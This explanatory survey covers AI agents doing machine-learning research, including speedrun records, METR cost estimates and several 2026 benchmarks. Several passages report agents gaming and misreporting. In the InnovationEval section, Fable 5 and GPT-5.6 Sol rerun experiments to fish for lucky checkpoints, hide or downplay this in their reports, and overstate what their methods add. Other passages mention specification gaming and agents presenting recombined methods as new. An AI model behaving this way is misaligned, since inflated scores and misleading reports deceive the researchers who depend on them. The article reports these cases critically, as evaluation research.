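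The stronger agents tested borderline changes on three seeds and used all eight only when the likely gain justified the extra runs. They kept weak but promising results until they could test them properly.

They also retried ideas that had failed. A change that doesn't help one version of a script may help after other parts have changed. Opus 5 returned to β2, which controls how long the size of past gradients affects an optimizer's updates, and set a record with a new value. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that made the script worse individually but worked well together. One of its late retests saved 31 steps.

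After adding something new, these agents retested the older parts and removed the ones that no longer helped. For example, Kimi K3 added a new form of normalization and then deleted two methods that had produced its previous record, because the normalization had made them useless. The agents in the spring experiment rarely did this without being told to.

Some agents ran small simulations before spending more GPU time. Kimi K3 had tried SOAP, an optimizer that rotates the gradients into different coordinates before scaling them, and got a loss of 4.79, while scripts using the Muon optimizer reached about 3.31. The agent then tested SOAP on a tiny problem with a known answer. After 400 steps, 79 percent of the original error was left, compared with less than 1 percent for plain gradient descent. The agent found that SOAP's updates were almost at right angles to the gradient, and that resetting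 one of the optimizer's stored averages whenever the coordinates changed improved their direction. With this repair, the real script's loss fell to 3.57. The agent dropped SOAP because even the repaired version was much worse than Muon.

A good simulation doesn't guarantee a better script, however. Muon uses an approximate calculation that should bring certain values close to 1. In simulation, Kimi K3 narrowed their range from 0.68–1.13 to 0.999–1.001, but the loss in real training rose by 0.0021, and the agent rejected the change. That rise may have been noise, because two equally good scripts on different seeds would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. If the two runs shared a seed, the agent had better grounds for its decision.

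### What does a one percent improvement cost?

In July 2026, METR compared the cost-effectiveness of agents and people on the wall-clock track. Its measure, the *expenditure horizon*, is the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement, with the agent achieving more on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones.

To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two contestants who had set 25 of the 82 records up to April 2026. They remembered spending about 142 hours on six of those records, which together made training 9.8 percent faster. That is about 14 hours per percent. METR also had a language model estimate the hours from the code and discussion behind every record. After correcting for the model's tendency to underestimate, METR got about 16 hours per percent. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per percent, which METR rounded to $2,500.

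METR then gave six models up to five days and $10,000 each, including GPU costs. The models started from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026 and could use four machines with eight GPUs each. Afterwards, METR ran every apparently improved script at least 40 more times. All of the progress that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to have made was noise. The other four models had made real gains, and their expenditure horizons were between $600 and $3,300.

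Opus 4.8 did best, gaining about 1.5 percent with $10,000. At METR's estimated rate, a person with the same budget would have gained about 4 percent. The person's gains would grow in proportion to spending, while the newer agents gained roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled. Going from $5,000 to $10,000 therefore helped them about as much as going from $500 to $1,000.

The contest's maintainer thought that about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth accepting. One rejected change froze part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. This saves time in the contest, but the exact rule is fitted so closely to the target that it would be of little use elsewhere.

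The horizon depends heavily on the estimate of human cost. If a 1 percent gain costs $1,000 of human labour, Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400, and the agent would still have been ahead when its budget ran out. The estimate is based on two interviews and a language model's guesses, which aren't enough to exclude either case. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

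METR counted the agents' GPU costs but not the contestants'. This probably didn't distort the comparison much, since the two contestants had each used only about $3,000 to $4,000 of computing for all their records. The agents spent 70 to 90 percent of their money on experiments because METR gave them constant access to 32 GPUs. METR expects a more economical scaffold would lower the cost of the same gains without making them much larger.

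Starting from a recent record reduced the risk that models would reuse improvements contestants had already found. In earlier tests that began with the 5-minute record from 2024, Opus 4.7's output included a plan to apply known speedrun improvements and named some that contestants had found after that record. METR left those results out. With the 85.56-second script, none of the models seemed to draw on any later record, but METR still couldn't tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic had trained models on the contest itself.

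### Task length and the human baseline

Agents look much better in METR's later tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

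Task length doesn't explain the difference well. The six records in METR's interviews took an average of about 24 hours, including failed ideas, which is within the longest time horizon from November. However, time horizons are based on tasks with known solutions, while a contestant who spends 24 hours on the speedrun may find that an idea could never have produced a gain.

The human baseline probably matters more. A skilled person attempting one of METR's tasks usually has to learn the problem first. The speedrun's contestants already knew theirs, and one of them had spent about 70 hours setting a first record, mostly learning the code and the submission process. A capable newcomer with eight hours would probably have made no improvement. An agent could therefore beat most skilled newcomers on an optimization problem and still be a poor substitute for the few people who know it best.

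The starting points also differed. METR's agents began with a script that dozens of people had improved, so the easiest gains were gone. Prime Intellect's agents began with a tuned but ordinary optimizer, and people had already shown that another 690 steps could be cut. This may be the main reason the August results look so much better than METR's, although the newer models certainly helped. Opus 4.8, which was in both experiments, made training about 1.5 percent faster in METR's and needed 8 percent fewer steps in Prime Intellect's, but time and steps are only loosely comparable.

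The models are also from different generations. METR's cost comparison used nothing newer than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which Fable 5 easily beat in August. Repeating it with the November models might give a much higher expenditure horizon. Separating the effects of the model and the human baseline would require giving newcomers, experienced contestants and current agents the same script and budget.

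METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study with a similar design, but with people and AI working together. Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the other group's eight-hour result, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Both groups had AI help, so the study measures the benefit of a newer model, not the total benefit of AI. It also suggests that tests of agents working alone miss part of their value to researchers.

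Agents do worse when nobody can check the result automatically. METR's November update included a task in which models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The speedrun has an exact score, but on a script with few easy gains left, much of the work is deciding which uncertain idea is worth a week of experiments. Its difficulty may therefore fall between that of tasks with automatic checks and that of tasks without them.

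Companies and evaluators now use versions of the speedrun to assess new models, usually on a much smaller scale. Prime Intellect notes that OpenAI runs the wall-clock track on one GPU for less than a day, and that Anthropic has its models optimize a network on a machine without GPUs. METR (2026) included a "Budget NanoGPT Speedrun" in its pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. In August, Fable 5 made half of its progress after the first day, which a test of a few hours would miss.

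### The wall-clock record falls to 6.7 seconds

The wall-clock record has fallen sharply since METR's test. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported a training time of 6.7 seconds on 28 October, down from 39.9 seconds. The same post lists the earlier records. Over the 13 records that followed the script METR's agents had started from, contestants cut the training time from 85.56 to 67.56 seconds, or by 21 percent. Another record then cut it to 39.9 seconds.

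The 39.9-second record combined many changes, including 8-bit arithmetic in more of the network, a new set of optimizers and a table with 84.6 million rows for short sequences of tokens. Brunborg's record takes the table idea much further. While the GPUs train the network, the machine's CPUs, which had been mostly idle, build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of training text. The table records which tokens followed a given sequence in that text. The network receives the most common ones as extra input and learns how much weight to give them.

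Hints help most with text that repeats, such as quotations and standard phrases. The validation text includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice*. On several passages like these, a network without hints has a loss between 3.4 and 4.6, compared with 0.03 to 0.19 for the new system. Most of the overall gain, though, comes from more ordinary phrases, such as birthday wishes and advertisements. The system reaches the contest's target partly by looking text up, so a 6.7-second run doesn't produce the same kind of model as the 45-minute run of 2024.

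An agent on the optimizer track couldn't have made this change, because the rules prohibit changing the network or its inputs. METR's agents were allowed to try something similar on the wall-clock track, but they mostly adjusted settings.

The new record also casts doubt on METR's estimate of human cost, which assumes that progress comes in small, regular steps. None of the records from early 2025 to April 2026 had contributed more than 8 percent. Going from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds is equivalent to about 178 successive improvements of 1 percent. At 16 hours each, these would take more than 2,800 hours and cost about $445,000, but Brunborg almost certainly needed far less time. If rare, large improvements like this one account for much of human progress, METR's figure of $2,500 per percent is too high, and agents that find only small improvements are further behind people than the July comparison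 suggested.

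## Do agents fall short in ideas or in carrying them out?

Agents rarely come up with new methods, but that explains only part of their poor results. When researchers gave an agent the full description of a recent training method, the agent still didn't match the published gains. Much of the difficulty seems to come after an agent has an idea and before it writes the code, when it has to work out the method's details and design experiments that test it fairly.

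The 2025 speedrun results suggested that agents fall short in both ideas and execution. On the earlier records, o3-mini mostly lacked the idea, and on the later ones it failed even with a hint. Newer models are much better programmers, so the balance between the two problems may have changed.

### How original were the agents' speedrun records?

METR sorted the 77 wall-clock records by where their ideas came from. It also rated the depth of each idea, meaning how far from obvious it was, with help from Claude Code.

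| Depth | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | The Muon optimizer (record 3) |
| Deep | A novel idea, or a surprising use of one from another field | An extra table of values for pairs of neighbouring tokens (record 62) |
| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | A batch size that grows in three phases (record 46) |
| Shallow | Using a library or tuning a setting | Lowering the logit cap from 30 to 15 (record 18) |

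An AI agent shares credit with a human contributor for four records. Hiverge improved the way GPUs share the work and adjusted the skip connections. Locus merged several steps of the loss calculation into one GPU program, and Aster made GPU code use memory more efficiently. Station raised the lowest learning rate and began training on shorter sequences. METR rates all four as shallow to moderate and none as invented. Station also found that the compiled code had been ignoring the setting for the attention window, a bug that people had missed for months.

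METR warns that four records can't show whether agents have shallower ideas than recent human contestants. About a third of the records since January 2025 contain an invented idea, so four records picked at random would contain no invented idea about a fifth of the time ((2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.20). It is also unclear how much the human contributors directed the agents.

Shallow ideas can also be very valuable. Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times faster, out of a total speedup of 31 times, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for deeper changes. An agent without any deep ideas could therefore have made most of the contest's progress up to March 2026, provided it could carry out the shallower ones. But even a shallow idea can be hard to carry out. METR describes the FlexAttention change as essentially a move to a new library, yet o3-mini recovered only about 4 percent of the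 speedup from that change when given pseudocode.

METR's ratings end before Brunborg's October record, which used a lookup table to make training almost six times faster. If the lookup table counts as a deep idea, deep ideas matter far more than the factor of 1.5 suggests.

### Tuning instead of new methods

In *NanoGPT-Bench*, a May 2026 test, agents used most of their compute to tune hyperparameters and recovered only 9.3 percent of recent human progress. Claude Code and Autoresearch reasoned about changes to the algorithm more often than Codex did, but still tended to avoid implementing them.

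The low score therefore doesn't show whether the agents lacked good ideas or failed to carry them out. They proposed some new algorithms in their reasoning but implemented few. They may also have had good reason to prefer tuning, because changing a setting takes one edit and one run, while a new algorithm can use up many runs before it works at all. A scaffold that reserved part of the budget for new algorithms could show whether the ideas were any good.

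Older models showed the same habit in a contest to train a small image classifier quickly. The LessWrong forum post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes the changes made by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as mostly shallow on METR's scale. Both models settled on nearly the same trick in every run, shortening training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Neither model could improve the fastest known script, so both worked from an older one. The newer Fable did improve the fastest script, though the post accuses it of specification gaming, or raising the score in ways the task's designers didn't intend.

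Prime Intellect's August agents produced no fundamentally new method either, but they were told only to minimize the number of training steps, so they had no particular reason to prefer a new method to a well-tuned old one.

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explicitly requires new methods. Each of its 140 tasks covers one component of a machine-learning system, such as an optimizer or a loss function. The agent sees complete code for at least three strong human methods and must invent a better one. Its method must work in at least three settings, and a limit on model size prevents the agent from winning by using a bigger network.

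The best human methods averaged 42.6 points on the benchmark's scale. The best of five agents, using Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 36.0, and the one using GPT-5.4 averaged 27.8. The agents could read the human code, and they would usually have scored higher by resubmitting it than by inventing something. Experts who read the submissions found that the agents mostly recombined parts of the methods they had been shown and presented the result as new. Few components were actually new, and the agents usually didn't explain why those components should help.

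The researchers also prompted the models to make engineering improvements instead of new science. The weaker models then scored higher, especially after several rounds of work, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same. This is fairly direct evidence that, for the weaker models, inventing is harder than tuning. The average scores show no such gap for the two strongest models.

Agents did unusually well in the area that includes optimizers. Opus 4.6 scored 50.1 there, against 41.3 for the best human methods, and two of the other four agents also beat the human score. Results on the speedrun's optimizer track may therefore overstate what agents can do in machine learning as a whole.

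### A test with the answer removed

A cleaner way to test whether agents lack ideas is to hide a recent discovery from an agent and see whether the agent finds something as good. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval. The hidden discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced in January.

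SDPO belongs to *post-training*, the stage when developers improve a language model already trained on a large body of text. Developers often have the model answer the same question several times and reward the correct answers. In one widely used method, GRPO, the reward for every token in an answer is that answer's score minus the group's average. If two of eight answers pass, the average score is 0.25, so every token in a passing answer gets +0.75 and every token in a failing one gets −0.25, even if only one line was wrong. If all eight fail, every token gets zero and the model learns nothing.

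SDPO makes use of the information in an error message:

1. The model answers a question, such as a programming problem.
2. A checker returns feedback, for example that line 73 divides by zero. If another attempt at the same question succeeded, the feedback includes that solution.
3. The same model reads the question and the feedback. It doesn't write a new answer, but recalculates how likely it would now be to write each token of the old one.
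4. Training makes tokens less likely if they look worse in the light of the feedback, and more likely if they look better.

The signal for each token is

ln(probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

In one of Hübotter and colleagues' examples, a model has to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to *n*. It writes `range(1, n + 1)` and is told that the list shouldn't include *n*. Suppose the model gave the "+" a probability of 0.9 before reading the feedback and 0.1 after. The training signal for that token is ln(0.1 / 0.9) ≈ −2.2, which discourages it. A token whose probability doesn't change gets a signal of zero. The model acts as its own teacher this way and can locate a mistake within an answer.

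An eight-billion-parameter model scored 48.8 percent on a set of competitive programming problems when trained with SDPO, and 41.2 percent when trained with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO needed only a quarter as many generated answers to match GRPO's final score.

### What the agents found instead

Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them for a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

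Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved, by a generous measure, 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15 percent. Fifteen percent of the 7.6-point gain on the programming problems would be about one point. Even this small improvement seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to.

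When they stopped making progress, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the random variation between them, which can also inflate speedrun results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the repeats in its report only in passing and only for some of the measures, while Sol left them out of its report. The transcripts show that both models recognized that the repeats would inflate their scores.

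Both reports also described the new mechanisms at length, although these mechanisms had little effect, and barely mentioned the earlier work they built on. Someone who relied on the reports would have thought that both agents had succeeded. Anyone using such an agent for research would therefore have to check its experiments as well as its conclusions, which takes up some of the time the agent saves.

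The result supports the view that agents fall short in ideas, but it rests on a single discovery. Hübotter and colleagues' method also worked well enough to publish, and many human teams with the same goal and budget would presumably have found nothing as good.

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) used a similar design with five papers from 2025, keeping each paper's data, tests and older methods but removing its main contribution. An agent using GPT-5 had up to 24 hours on one GPU and beat the older methods in only one of 15 runs. In that run, it also beat the paper's own solution, so the model could occasionally find a very good method.

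The GPT-5 agent completed only 26.5 percent of the sub-tasks on average, even though a sub-task counts as complete once it has any valid result, however poor. Most of its failures are therefore weak evidence about the quality of its ideas. But GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer agents are much better at getting experiments to run.

### Agents that already knew the method

Agents seem to need more than the idea behind SDPO to match its result. Owen and Bye could test this because newer models came out while they were still working on the evaluation. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and both showed signs of remembering its details. Owen and Bye also reran Fable 5 with the paper's text. None of the three models matched the original result.

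GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a method based on a partial version of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its report, but it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad experiments. The change it then presented as its main novelty contributed little to its score.

Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as is finding them. The run with the full text is the best evidence for this, because a model working from memory may have forgotten something important. The task also asked for a novel technique, which gave Astra and Fable 5.1 a reason not to copy SDPO exactly.

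SDPO is easy to describe but sensitive to details. Hübotter and colleagues found that training became much more stable when they based the teacher on a slowly changing average of the model instead of its latest version, and used a symmetric measure of the difference between teacher and student. An agent that implements only the central idea could easily see unstable training and conclude that the idea doesn't work. This may be what happened to Fable 5.1, although other mistakes could have had the same effect.

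Engineers given the same text and 3,000 GPU-hours would be a useful comparison. If most of them also fell short of the published scores, the paper or the setup would be part of the problem.

### How much does the missing detail matter?

*ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this question and covers 11 sciences, including mathematics, biology and computer science. It tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on the same 60 research projects, varying the amount of help but keeping the data, required output and scoring the same.

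| What the agent gets | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The method and the full procedure | 50.9 | – |
| The method only | 29.1 | −21.8 |
| Only the goal and the data | 26.6 | −2.5 |
| The goal and the data, plus irrelevant information | 27.0 | +0.4 |

In one project, the agent has to predict how a two-dimensional system changes over time. With full guidance, it gets the governing equation, a numerical method for solving it and the solver's steps. At the next level, it gets only the type of equation to use and suitable numerical approaches. With a free choice, it gets only the observations and must find the equation itself.

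Removing the details accounts for nearly 90 percent of the total loss, and removing the method for about 10 percent. The pattern holds for all 18 agents. Removing the details lowered their scores by 13 to 28 points. Leaving the method open as well lowered them by a further 7 points at most, and three agents scored slightly higher when they could choose the method themselves. Zhou and colleagues therefore conclude that the main bottleneck is turning a method into a working procedure. Elsewhere they say the central challenge is deciding which procedure to follow, but that could mean working out the steps as well as picking a method.

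Even with full guidance, the agents scored only about 51 on average. If 100 is achievable on every task, they lost more points while following written instructions than from all the missing guidance.

Three features of the test make the 90 percent figure less decisive than it looks. First, choosing a suitable known method is much easier than inventing one, so a loss of 2.5 points can't show that agents have enough original ideas. Second, the details include scientific choices, so an agent that has to find the right equation within a given type is still doing part of the thinking. Third, Zhou and colleagues always removed the details before the method. An agent that can't turn a named method into a working procedure gains little from the name, so its score had less room to fall when the method was removed too. Giving agents detailed advice on running experiments without naming the method would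 help separate the effects.

Agents also used the most tokens when they had only partial help. They used 6.91 million per project when they knew only the method, compared with 4.35 million with full guidance and about 5.4 million with a free choice. Zhou and colleagues suggest that naming the method committed agents to one approach but left them to reconstruct all its details. This resembles DeepSeek-R1's results in 2025, when a single hint often led it to attempt complicated changes that crashed.

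### Reasonable hypotheses, poor experiments

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when there is no score to improve. They gave an agent the main research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agent's work. In this setup, which Kirgis and colleagues call a *shadow evaluation*, the agent can't look up the answer because the paper is unpublished, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem.

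One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it was built for. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 for the model and more money for GPUs.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, although the agents had done well on both the initial ideas and the engineering. Their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' early ideas, and the reviewers found them reasonable. The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing GPU machines that kept crashing. Nine of 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

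The agents failed mostly between forming ideas and carrying them out, when they had to test their hypotheses. The agent working on personas planned to explore three methods over 42 hours. It saw some positive results from the first method, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches on data with artificial changes and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but spent them on a paper arguing that no good detector of this kind exists. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

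The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same problems as the human reviewers. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments. They had the tools to start again with a fresh copy of the model, but rarely did.

The agents also showed little of the score inflation seen in InnovationEval. They dropped their more attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and they reported negative results. This may be because they had no single score to raise by repeating runs, but the models and instructions also differed.

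Lyu and colleagues found a similar weakness in judgement using a numerical score. In five language-model training tasks, they let agents divide a fixed amount of computing among experiments of different sizes. An agent could use less computing by trying an idea on a small model before testing it on a large one, as human researchers often do. Four of the five agents scored lower than under the fixed schedule. Web search and explanations from the original papers brought only modest gains, so a lack of information was probably not the main problem.

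Kirgis and colleagues' study is limited because it covers only two questions and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the problem. Some of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which they disclose as a possible source of bias. The researchers have published the reviews and much of the other material so that others can check their interpretation.

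They also couldn't test Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If the same limits applied in InnovationEval, they may explain part of Fable 5's poor result there.

### Could a stricter scaffold fix this?

The scaffold may cause some of these failures. In a reply to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, AI as Normal Technology's essay about the shadow evaluation, a reader argues that budgeting time, calling in reviewers and deciding when work is good enough depend on the whole system around the model. If so, a better scaffold might improve the results without a better model.

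A scaffold could automatically enforce some of the rules the agents broke, such as the nine-page limit that both papers exceeded. One agent declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, and both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. In PaperBench, a scaffold that prevented early stopping and prompted smaller steps nearly doubled o1's score.

The scaffold required 48 hours of exploration before the agent could start writing, but a second copy of the model could waive this rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. Removing this exception would have forced the agents to explore for the full 48 hours, but it might not have led them to explore better directions.

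Kirgis and colleagues tested the objection by repeating the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, using a scaffold that restarted the agent whenever it stopped with budget left and gave it a new review of its draft. This time the agent spent all $3,000, in just over two days. It spent most of the money trying different hypotheses and had too little left to test the best one properly. It improved on the earlier run by finding a dataset with real changes rather than artificial ones, but its experiments were still too small, and it made no original contribution.

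The rerun changed both the model and the scaffold and covered only one question, so it can't show how much each change contributed. It does suggest that forcing an agent to continue solves only the problem of stopping early. Kirgis and colleagues had also asked Fable 5 to improve their original scaffold after some trial runs. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, much like the agents it was supposed to correct.

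In ASI-Bench, two models did much better in Claude Code than in their own companies' scaffolds. The switch added the most points when the models had full instructions.

| Model | Gain from Claude Code with full guidance | Gain with only the goal and data |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.7 | 14.4 points | 4.1 points |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 14.0 points | 5.0 points |

These scaffolds seem to matter more for following a procedure than for working one out. The difference is smaller, though, in proportion to the original scores. MiMo's score rose by 50 percent with full guidance and by 43 percent without it. The newer Kimi K3 scored about the same in both scaffolds at every level of guidance.

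Switching GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex from "xhigh" to "ultra" raised its score more when it had only the goal and the data (10.7 points) than when it had full guidance (9.0 points). The switch also more than doubled the cost. The ultra setting coordinates several agents, so the gain may come from better organization, more computing or both. Kirgis and colleagues used the same model and setting in their Codex rerun, where the agent had to decide itself what counted as a convincing result.
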